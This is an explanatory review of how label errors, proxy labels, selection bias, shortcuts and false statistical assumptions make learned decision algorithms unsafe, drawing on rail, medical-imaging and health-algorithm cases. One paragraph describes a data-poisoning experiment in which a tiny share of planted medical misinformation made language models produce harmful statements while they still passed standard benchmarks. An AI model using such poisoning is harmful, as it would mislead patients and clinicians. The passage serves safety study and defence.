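# How flaws in training data and statistical assumptions affect the safety of learned decision-making algorithms

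## What a learned algorithm takes from its data, and what a safety case must show

A learned algorithm makes decisions using a model fitted to data rather than rules written by an engineer. Developers use such algorithms, or are trying them out, in self-driving cars, medical imaging, avionics and traffic control, where a wrong decision can injure or kill people. An algorithm can make unsafe decisions if its training examples contain wrong answers or leave out situations, or if the statistical method used to fit the model relies on false assumptions. Developers also tend to take their test examples from the same collection as the training examples, so testing can miss a flaw that runs through the whole collection. Safety engineering grew up around software that people design and write line by line, and many of its methods work only for such software.

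### A camera on a railway line

On a driverless train, a program might have to decide from each front-camera picture whether something is blocking the track. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, call obstacle detection the most challenging of the driver's functions to replace. Because so few measurements existed of how well human drivers do it, they published 711 from controlled experiments. Engineers are already working on related problems. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes a detector that marks which parts of a camera picture are track, from safe.trAIn, a research project that aims at a safety case for a driverless regional train. But Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), writing from the train maker Alstom in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, report that railways in regular service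 currently apply AI only where safety does not depend on it, which excludes obstacle detection.

Nobody can write a rule that picks out every obstacle. A fallen tree, a cow and a person in a dark coat at dusk are all obstacles, but a plastic bag probably isn't. So the developers collect examples. Each example is a picture with a label, which is the recorded answer, "obstacle" or "clear". The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns the pixel values of a picture into an answer. A deep neural network, the usual kind of model for pictures, has millions or billions of parameters.

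Training means finding good values for the parameters, and "good" needs a definition. The loss function supplies it. In its simplest form it is an average over the *n* training examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's answer with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the penalty for the difference between answer and label. The training program works out which small change to each parameter would lower $L$, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

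The formula contains only pictures, labels and penalties, with no term for what a railway engineer means by an obstacle. If somebody labelled a picture of a child on the line "clear", answering "clear" lowers the loss. Unless the developers choose $\ell$ to weight the errors differently, missing the child adds the same loss as braking for the plastic bag. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020), who come from the rail and certification industries, therefore want developers to justify the loss function to the safety assessor. They argue that counting errors is not enough because errors differ in importance, but they concede that weighting them properly may be hard when the data are large and complex.

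A model with that many parameters can also fit chance details of its training pictures and then do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. To detect this, developers split the collection. They fit the parameters on the training data, often check progress on separate validation data, and hold back the test data until the end. The share of test pictures that the finished model gets wrong is its test error. Test error is a sound check on overfitting but a weak check on the collection itself. If every picture was taken in summer, a low test error is no evidence that the model will work in snow.

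Whether snow matters depends on where the train is supposed to run. Engineers call the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain (ODD). Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a 2025 German specification that defines the term for rail. In their small factory example, a model inspects photographs of welds, and experts set limits on the brightness, the rotation of the picture (−30° to +30°) and the shift of the workpiece (up to 5 millimetres). An open railway line needs a much longer list, including weather, light, speed, curves, vegetation and level crossings, and it is harder to know when that list is complete.

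### How engineers justify conventional safety software

In this field, a safe system can still carry some risk. The US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates for that use.

Engineers begin with the hazards, the ways the system could cause harm. For the camera, the main hazard is the detector signalling "no obstacle" when one is present, as Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) put it in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, their study of slow driverless freight trains. From each hazard the engineers derive requirements, such as the distance at which the system must report an object of a given size. They then divide the requirements among components and write code for each component,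 recording which part of the design serves which requirement.

Verification goes through the same stages in reverse. Reviewers compare the code with the design and the design with the requirements, and testers try each component, then the components together, then the whole system. Testers can use few test cases because they know the structure of the program. If a train must brake above 80 km/h, they try 79, 80 and 81, and they can see from the code that it does nothing unusual at 43.

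The developers gather all this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In British nuclear practice, this argument should have two parts. The developers show excellence at every stage of production, and an independent reviewer examines whether the finished system is fit for its purpose.

The procedure is based on a distinction between random and systematic faults. Hardware wears out and breaks at random moments, so engineers give it a failure rate. Conventional software does not wear out, and a mistake in it produces the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. Safety standards therefore treat software faults as systematic, as Braband and Schäbe explain, and prescribe a development process strict enough to reduce them to an acceptable level.

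### Failures per hour, per demand and per picture

How strict the process must be depends on the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4. The grade depends on the consequences of a failure and on whatever else might prevent the harm. It does not depend on how the system works internally, so Braband and Schäbe conclude that a learned algorithm with a safety task needs a SIL like any other system with such a task. On the Copenhagen Metro, speed control has SIL 4 and door management has SIL 3.

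Each grade has a numerical target on one of two scales. A function that works continuously or often has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. One that rarely has to act has a limit on the probability of failure per demand, meaning each time it must act. The table combines the hourly bands that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give for rail with the per-demand bands in a document from Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial equipment maker. That document sets the dividing line between the two scales at one demand a year.

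| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour (more than one demand a year) | Probability of failure per demand (at most one demand a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

At 10⁻⁸ per hour, one dangerous failure would occur in about 11,400 years of continuous running.

Multiplying the probability of failure per demand by the number of demands per hour gives the failure rate per hour. Gleirscher and colleagues do this for a detector with two channels, one a neural network and the other conventional image processing. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. If the train meets an obstacle, or the camera delivers a degraded picture, twice in 24 hours, the hazard rate is 0.0016 ×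 2/24, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, an arithmetic error that does not affect the argument.) They adopt a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, so this detector's hazard rate is more than a thousand times too high.

If the same detector, with its algorithm unchanged, is used on a line where an obstacle appears once a year, its rate drops to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is in the SIL 2 band, and the per-demand column also gives SIL 2.

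An error rate per picture must also be converted into the probability of a hazard, because a camera takes many pictures of the same obstacle as the train approaches, and a single miss may do no harm while a long run of misses does. *The missing link* (2021) addresses this problem in a safety case for the perception component of an automated car, where the hazard is a sequence of errors in single frames. For example, repeatedly misplacing an oncoming car can lead to a wrong estimate of its speed and then to a dangerous left turn. The paper gives a formula that bounds the probability of such a sequence using the probabilities of errors in single frames. The formula may have to differ from one driving condition to another.

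The probability of repeated errors depends on whether they are independent. If a detector misses an obstacle in 1% of pictures and the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible. But if the misses all come from one kind of object that the model never recognises, ten in a row are as likely as one. Many errors are also harmless because nothing is in the way when they happen. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) accounts for this masking and calculates, from recorded traffic on German highways, that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ for the vehicle to average a million hours between failures.

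Even careful writers skip these steps. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems, and conclude that statistical learning alone cannot close the gap. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues likewise compare accuracies of 80–99% with the hourly SIL targets. The gap may well be large, as it was for the freight-train detector, but these comparisons cannot measure it because a share of photographs and a rate per hour have different units.

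### When the data take the place of the design

The clearest account of how learning affects the conventional argument is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study that the safety consultancy Adelard wrote under contract for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British nuclear regulator. The study is not regulatory policy. ONR's *Our research* describes commissioned research as support for decisions that the regulator makes independently.

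Adelard's central observation is that the training data in effect provide the specification. The written requirement for a learned component stays general, such as "detect obstacles on the track", because no one can state the right answer for every possible picture. If they could, Adelard adds, they could probably program the function without learning. The examples fill in the rest, and the model follows them even where they differ from what the engineers intended. For instance, whoever labelled the pictures of plastic bags decided whether the train brakes for a bag, perhaps without noticing that this was a safety decision.

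Suppose the detector misses a crouching track worker during trials. With conventional software, an engineer would replay the event, find the faulty condition in the code, trace it to a design decision or a missing requirement, correct it, and retest the affected parts. With the learned detector, the code may have run correctly, and the wrong answer came from millions of parameters, none of which represents crouching people. Adelard considers it often very difficult, or even meaningless, to attribute such a failure to a particular part of the model. The engineers may reasonably suspect that the training data contained too few crouching people, but they have no chain of design documents to confirm it.

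Like the diagnosis, the repair can't be confined to one part of the model. The developers can add several hundred pictures of crouching workers and retrain, but training adjusts the parameters for all pictures at once, so the new model may miss something the old one found. Even training on the same examples in a different order can change the result noticeably. In Adelard's view, almost any change to the data or the training process therefore requires revalidating the whole model, and developers who repeat this cycle many times risk fitting the model to their test cases.

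Simple models avoid some of these problems. An auditor can read a small decision tree from top to bottom, and Lefebvre Renard and colleagues regard such models as the only safe way at present to get explanations that people can trust. But simple models seldom work well enough on camera pictures. With the models that do, testers can no longer rely on checking a few values around a threshold, such as 79, 80 and 81 km/h, because nobody can be sure that the model behaves predictably between two tested pictures.

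The division between systematic and random failure is also hard to apply to trained models. A trained model that no longer changes gives the same answer to the same picture, so its failures are systematic in principle. But no one can describe in advance which pictures will cause them, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat them as random. Braband and Schäbe had already proposed assigning the algorithm part of the failure budget that a SIL allows for random hardware faults. European rail standards do not yet provide for this, and Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that those standards alone cannot support certification of their detector.

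Learned components weaken both parts of the British nuclear safety argument. Good practice for developing them is still unsettled, which makes it harder to show excellence in production, and independent examiners can do little with a large trained model except feed it inputs and look at the outputs. Adelard judges it infeasible at present to make a learned component as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications, but does not rule out using one at a nuclear site. British operators have to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and a fallible component can meet that requirement if it removes more risk than it adds, for instance by sparing a worker a dose of radiation.

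Part of the difficulty is that machine learning and safety engineering have "different methods, standards, and cultures", as the National Academies reported in their first finding. The committee concluded that the two fields must reconcile these differences if learned components are to deliver on either performance or safety. Safety engineers first define the environment in which a system will work. Machine-learning researchers, by the committee's account, prefer methods that work across many environments and often train on data collected for another purpose, so only the data define where the model can be expected to work. This is the committee's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the camera example well enough, since one engineer asks for the test error and the other for the hazard rate, and neither figure can substitute for the other.

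Engineers disagree about where the evidence in a safety case for a learned algorithm should come from. Some hold that developers can specify and check training data much as they specify and check a design. Others would measure how often the trained algorithm fails. A third group expects the algorithm to be wrong sometimes, whatever its data, and would build a system around it that stays safe when it is.

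## How errors, omissions and bias in data become errors in decisions

Data can lead a learned algorithm to make bad decisions even when every entry is accurate. A correct hospital bill, for example, may be a poor measure of how ill the patient was. Errors in the data also cause harm, but in several of the best-documented cases, standard methods applied to real records produced faulty models that passed the usual tests. People found the faults by comparing the models' outputs with information outside the labels or by reading the models' rules. Most of these cases come from medicine, probably because hospitals keep records detailed enough for researchers to check afterwards.

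### Wrong labels

People who label thousands of dusk pictures from a train's front camera will overlook some of the people on the track. They will less often see a person who isn't there, so their mistakes run mostly in one direction. Let $p$ be the probability that a picture of a given kind really shows an obstacle, and let $m$ be the fraction of real obstacles that the labellers record as "clear". The label then reads "obstacle" with probability

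$$q=(1-m)\,p$$

A model with enough examples learns $q$, because its loss function compares its outputs only with the labels. Suppose $m$ is 0.3 and the train brakes when the model's output is above 0.5. The output exceeds 0.5 only when $p$ exceeds 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. When the true probability $p$ is between 0.50 and 0.71, the train keeps going even though an obstacle is more likely than not. If the labellers miss at least half of the obstacles, the output never exceeds 0.5 and the train never brakes.

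Random slips in both directions have a different effect. If the labellers swap a fraction $e$ of all answers, whatever the right answer was, the model learns

$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

Here $p=0.5$ gives $q=0.5$ for every $e$, so the cut-off does not move as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) notes that researchers commonly believe deep networks tolerate wrong labels well. The formula supports this belief for symmetric errors and this cut-off.

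A safety function would seldom use a cut-off of 0.5, though. If missing an obstacle is 19 times as bad as a needless stop, the train should brake whenever $p$ exceeds 1/20. With 5% of the labels swapped at random, even an empty track scores 0.05, and the train would stop for almost anything. The developers would notice that quickly. If instead 30% of obstacles are left unlabelled, the cut-off effectively rises from 0.05 to about 0.07, which makes the train less cautious and is much harder to notice.

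Developers who knew the miss rate $m$ could correct the output by dividing it by $1-m$, but only if $m$ were the same for every kind of picture, which it rarely is. Suppose labellers overlook 60% of crouching workers but only 5% of standing ones. A picture that almost certainly shows a crouching worker ($p=0.9$) then scores 0.36, while a doubtful upright shape ($p=0.5$) scores 0.475. Because the less likely picture scores higher, no single cut-off can accept the crouching worker and reject the doubtful shape.

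Testing doesn't reveal the labellers' mistakes if the same people labelled the test pictures. Suppose 60 of 100 similar dusk pictures show a person, and the labellers miss 18 of the 60. The labels then record 42 obstacles and 58 clear tracks. A detector that always answers "obstacle" is right about 60 pictures but scores 42, while one that always answers "clear" is right about 40 but scores 58. The worse detector gets the higher score, and a larger test set labelled the same way would only make the developers more confident in choosing it.

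Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of pictures, text and sound. The rates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of quick sketches. To find the errors, a program compared each label with a model's predictions and flagged the examples where the predictions most clearly favored another label. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or a random sample of them in the two largest sets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it, and about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

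In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors in 50,000 pictures, or almost 6%. Experts who spent about a minute on each picture also found errors in 16% of a sample of pictures that the program had not flagged, which raised the estimate for the whole set towards 20%. In more than half of these additional errors, two labels both fit the picture, so the higher estimate reflects ambiguity as much as plain mistakes.

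Northcutt and colleagues then ranked 34 existing ImageNet models using the original labels and again using the corrected ones. Over the full test set, the ranking hardly changed. On the pictures whose wrong labels had an agreed correction, it nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Some of this reversal was inevitable, because a model that gives one answer per picture cannot match both the old label and the new one. The flagging program also relied on a close relative of ResNet-18, which may have favoured that family of models.

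The larger networks reproduced more of the wrong labels on test pictures outside their training data. They could do so because the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, labellers tend to confuse similar animals, such as tigers and cheetahs. The study does not establish whether the networks learned this pattern from the training labels or whether researchers produced the same effect by choosing designs for years by their scores on this test set. If the share of mislabelled test pictures rose from 2.9% to about 9%, the small network would score higher on the corrected labels than ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family, but ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels.

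Northcutt and colleagues advise developers to correct the test labels even if they cannot afford to correct the training labels. Routine data cleaning does not replace this work. According to *The Machine Learning Validation Challenge*, an article from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, data scientists spend up to 80% of their time cleaning data without finding or correcting every error, and they can hardly predict how the remaining errors will affect the model.

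Language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn to predict the next word in a text. That word serves as the label, so a false sentence in the training text works like a run of wrong labels. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical misinformation in a standard training collection. Replacing 0.001% of the text made the resulting models more likely to produce harmful medical statements, yet they did as well on the usual medical question sets as models trained on the clean text. The experiment measures how sensitive such models are to deliberate misinformation concentrated on chosen topics. It doesn't measure how often ordinary errors in medical text have this effect.

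### A convenient measure in place of the one that matters

Sometimes no one has recorded the quantity that a decision depends on, so developers train the algorithm on a related quantity, called a proxy. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex illnesses receive extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms. Insurers and hospitals do not record how much care each patient needs, so the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year.

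The researchers had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had on average 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

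The algorithm predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately must then underestimate how ill Black patients are. More data or a better fitting method would have improved the prediction of cost without correcting this error.

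The *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, distinguishes between integrity, which means that data are correct and unaltered, and fidelity, which means that they correspond well to the real thing they are supposed to describe. The cost data had integrity, and an audit of the billing records would have found nothing wrong, but they lacked fidelity as a description of health.

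To test how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only the quantity each model predicted. They then examined the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Quantity the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients among the top 3% |
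|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though all three models perform reasonably well on ordinary measures of accuracy and a developer could defend any of the labels.

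Doctors had the final say on most enrolments but corrected little of the score's bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9%. These figures are a reason for caution about relying on human review to catch a biased score.

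The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, keeping the inputs and training process the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested the change on stored records, before any use on patients, but the result shows that the label caused most of the disparity.

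### Outcomes that people had already changed

A recorded outcome includes the effects of anything people did to change it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project at several institutions that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature of the patient a weight. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.) A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, and one strange rule was that patients with asthma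 had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. But the project needed to know something else:

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, sent home})\quad\text{and not}\quad P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, usual care})$$

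Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of asthmatic patients would die at home and that intensive care cuts this to 5%, which is the rate the model learns. About 11% of all patients died in the data set that Caruana and colleagues later studied, so asthmatics would appear to be at lower risk than average, and the model would recommend sending home the patients most endangered by it. The 5% rate would also match the test records, because those patients received the same treatment.

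The project's members knew several ways to correct what the neural networks had learned about asthma, but they gave up the networks because they worried about what else the networks had learned that nobody could see. They used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but as a single weight that an expert could change by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old data sets, which covered 14,199 patients. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features, and a doctor can look at every curve. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843). It found the asthma pattern again, and also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients. The team suspects the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive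 care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, adds that the networks of the 1990s had probably learned the same about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed because the rule-based method produced no rules about them. No one can now check the old networks, but the project's caution seems to have been justified.

The curves also exposed missing data. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of the patients, because the hospitals entered zero when the rate was normal or unmeasured. A blood test of kidney function had many zeros for a similar reason, and the model lowered the predicted risk of patients who had not had the test. Doctors seldom order it for people who look healthy, so a missing result reflected their judgement of the patient's health. If a hospital started to order the test for everybody, the model would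 lose that information even though the model itself had not changed.

Correcting this kind of flaw is difficult. Deleting the asthma column is simple, but a model may still identify many asthmatics from related entries such as wheezing. Recording every asthmatic as a death would make the model's predictions cautious, but it would confuse needing care with dying. The cleanest remedy would be to vary treatment at random and record the results, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical. A railway could make the same mistake if it labelled old footage by whether a collision followed. On a curve where drivers always sound the horn, people on the track would appear to be at low risk, and a driverless train trained on that footage might not sound its horn there.

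### Which cases get into the collection

Cases do not all have the same chance of entering a data set. If those with an obstacle enter with probability $s_1$ and those without enter with probability $s_0$, the odds in the data set differ from the odds on the line by the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{s_1}{s_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the police take nine in ten recordings of people on the tracks as evidence, and the railway trains its detector on the remaining recordings. Among unclear images that would show a person half the time, the odds of a person fall from 1 to 0.1, so the model learns a probability of about 9% instead of 50%.

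Developers often shift these odds on purpose, for instance by adding rare cases, and they can correct for the shift when they know the ratio. The shift does harm when nobody knows the ratio or when it varies with the source of the cases. In its study for the British nuclear regulator, Adelard asks for training data that match the task both in the types of cases and in how often each type occurs.

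*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled "pneumonia" was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana. The difference was partly due to the patients, because most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines that staff take to people too unstable to go to the radiology department. It was also partly due to the labels, because the program that processed Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

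To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers built five collections, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Overall, 5% of the patients in each collection had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model reached an AUC of 0.739 on test pictures from those hospitals and 0.732 on pictures from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it reached 0.899 on pictures from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. Skewed selection thus improved the test result a good deal and probably made the model worse. The improvement is clear, but the deterioration is less certain because the Indiana pictures included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the margins of error are wide.

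### Shortcuts

The skewed collections could raise the score only if the model could tell the hospitals apart. The hospital would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data set but has no stable link to the right answer. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital from the X-ray alone, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Much of the evidence was in the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the left or right side of the body, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

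In the natural, unbalanced data, the hospital an image came from strongly predicted whether it showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai contributed 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images from the two hospitals, while about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image reaches an AUC of 0.861. The model reached 0.931 on both hospitals together. When the researchers tested the same model on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital could not help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Breaking down the test result by source was therefore enough to expose the shortcut, without data from a new hospital.

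Training and testing within a single hospital wouldn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient images from emergency department images without error. The researchers learned why only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than emergency patients (32.8%), so even within one hospital, knowing which machine took an image helped predict the disease.

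The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version. Developers in a hurry took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a data set from 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The model they trained did very well on test X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

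The gap could have arisen because published figures tend to show striking cases, from which the model might have learned real but unusually clear signs of disease. To check this, the team counted a Spanish picture as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained. Simpler models had the same gap, so the network's size is unlikely to have caused it.

They then looked for the features that the model relied on. Heat maps of its most influential pixels often highlighted the side markers, the edges of the X-ray and the diaphragm, as well as the lungs. A second kind of network, trained to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, altered the lungs but also added or removed markers. The researchers also swapped the side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. In the uninfected patient's X-ray, the new marker multiplied the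 model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, far more than nearly all of 1,000 random patches of the same size. This test used only one pair of X-rays. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of an X-ray, where they tended to appear in the positive set, also raised the odds several hundredfold.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital, so testing a model at another hospital won't expose them. DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position differed between positive and negative pictures in a similar way in both of their data sets, so the score on the Spanish pictures was probably still too high. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that arises from treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube in the chest, and many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" already show the tube. A model that learns to find tubes could do well at every hospital and still fail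 in an emergency department, where the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a tube yet.

Later work has made such features easier to find. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each detect one particular shortcut and tested whether they could separate positive from negative images. In COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, they could do so using differences in sharpness and contrast. Three collections curated by medical professionals showed neither difference. However, one of the three supplied the images of infected Spanish patients in DeGrave's study, where the negative images came from a separate archive and the trained model still failed to generalize. A collection can therefore pass this check on its own but become misleading when a developer combines it with another.

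*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists shortcuts among the main reasons a systematic review one year into the pandemic found no models fit for clinical use. It warns that adding more data does not necessarily help. Another thousand images from the same two sources would carry the same clue. The pipeline instead checks a collection automatically before training and flags images for a person to review.

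### When harm to a group is also a loss of safety

Researchers often discuss these cases as fairness problems, so safety engineers may leave them to others. But fairness and safety are distinct concerns. Here, a model is unfair to a group if it makes more harmful errors about that group than about others, and it is less safe if it causes more harm overall. If labellers overlook 30% of people on the track, regardless of group, the detector becomes more dangerous, but comparing groups will not reveal the problem. A developer could also remove a disparity without helping anyone, by making the detector worse for the people it used to serve well.

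Averages can hide a serious failure for a small group. Suppose a detector at a level crossing misses 10% of wheelchair users and 1% of everybody else, and that wheelchair users make up 2% of the people who cross. The overall miss rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1%, or 1.18%. That is barely above 1%, so a safety target based on the average would hardly reflect the failure, although wheelchair users are ten times as likely to be missed. At a crossing next to a rehabilitation clinic, where half of the people might use wheelchairs, the same detector would miss 5.5% of people, and its failure to detect wheelchair users would be the main safety problem there.

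In the pneumonia project, the model's misjudgement of people with asthma put those same people in danger, because sending them home would have raised the number of deaths.

The health-cost algorithm is less clear-cut, because the answer depends on what the programme is for. If its purpose is to find the sickest patients, the cost label failed Black patients and weakened the programme as a whole. Patients in the top 3% by predicted cost had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, while those in the top 3% by predicted illness had 14.8%. The cost label also disadvantaged patients of any background who were very ill but had spent little on care. If the purpose is to find the patients who will cost the most, the original label worked better than the alternatives. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme was partly meant to save money, but they note that such programmes do not reduce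 costs overall and work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, which is a reason to judge the algorithm by illness.

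## The statistical assumptions made in training

An algorithm trained on accurate, well-labelled data can still be unsafe, because the fitting method adds its own assumptions. These are necessary because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many answers for the cases in between. Developers usually make assumptions about how the inputs relate to the outcome, where future cases will come from, why some records are missing and how serious each kind of mistake is. Checking the data entry by entry will not reveal whether one of these assumptions is false.

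### Four data sets with the same fitted line

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four sets of points, which Braband and Schäbe use to show what can go wrong when a safety decision depends on a fitted model. Each set has eleven $(x, y)$ pairs. Least squares, the standard method, fits the straight line with the smallest average squared error (the loss), and that line is $y = 3 + 0.5x$ for all four sets. The averages, spreads and correlations also agree to about two decimal places, as does the loss, which is about 1.25 for each set.

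Plotting the sets shows how they differ. In the first, the points scatter evenly around the line, which describes them reasonably well. In the second, they lie on a smooth arch. The largest $x$ in that set is 14, and extending the line to $x = 20$ would give a prediction of 13, whereas the arch falls to about −1 there. In the third, ten points lie almost exactly on a flatter line, and a single outlier makes the fitted line steeper. In the fourth, ten points share the value $x = 8$, so the eleventh, at $x = 19$, alone determines the slope. If that point's $y$ value had been 9.5 instead of 12.5, the slope would have been 0.23 instead of 0.5.

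Each of these points could be an accurate measurement. Braband and Schäbe conclude that the model must have the right form, because otherwise no amount of data or training will produce a good fit, and that the sampling must suit the intended use. They also want developers to have a way to detect outliers and a justified measure of fit.

Detecting an outlier doesn't settle what to do with it, because it may be a mistake or the only example of a rare hazard. Braband and Schäbe make a similar point about a single misclassified training example near the boundary between two classes. The example may be an oddity, or the model may be wrong about the whole region around it. An engineer can examine a plot of eleven points to consider such questions, but nobody can plot the millions of numbers in a camera picture.

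### The size of the tail

A wrong model form can do great damage far from the average, where data are scarce and safety margins are set. For example, a railway might measure how far its driverless trains run before they stop, and find an average of 500 metres with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 metres. The railway wants a margin that a train will overrun only about once in a million stops. If the distances follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the margin should be 4.75 standard deviations, which is 95 metres.

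But a few stops on wet leaves may be much longer than the rest. A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has a heavier tail, meaning that it gives extreme values more probability. After scaling it to the same variance, the probability of exceeding the average by more than $k$ standard deviations is

$$P(k)=\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\arctan\frac{1}{k}-\frac{k}{1+k^{2}}\right)$$

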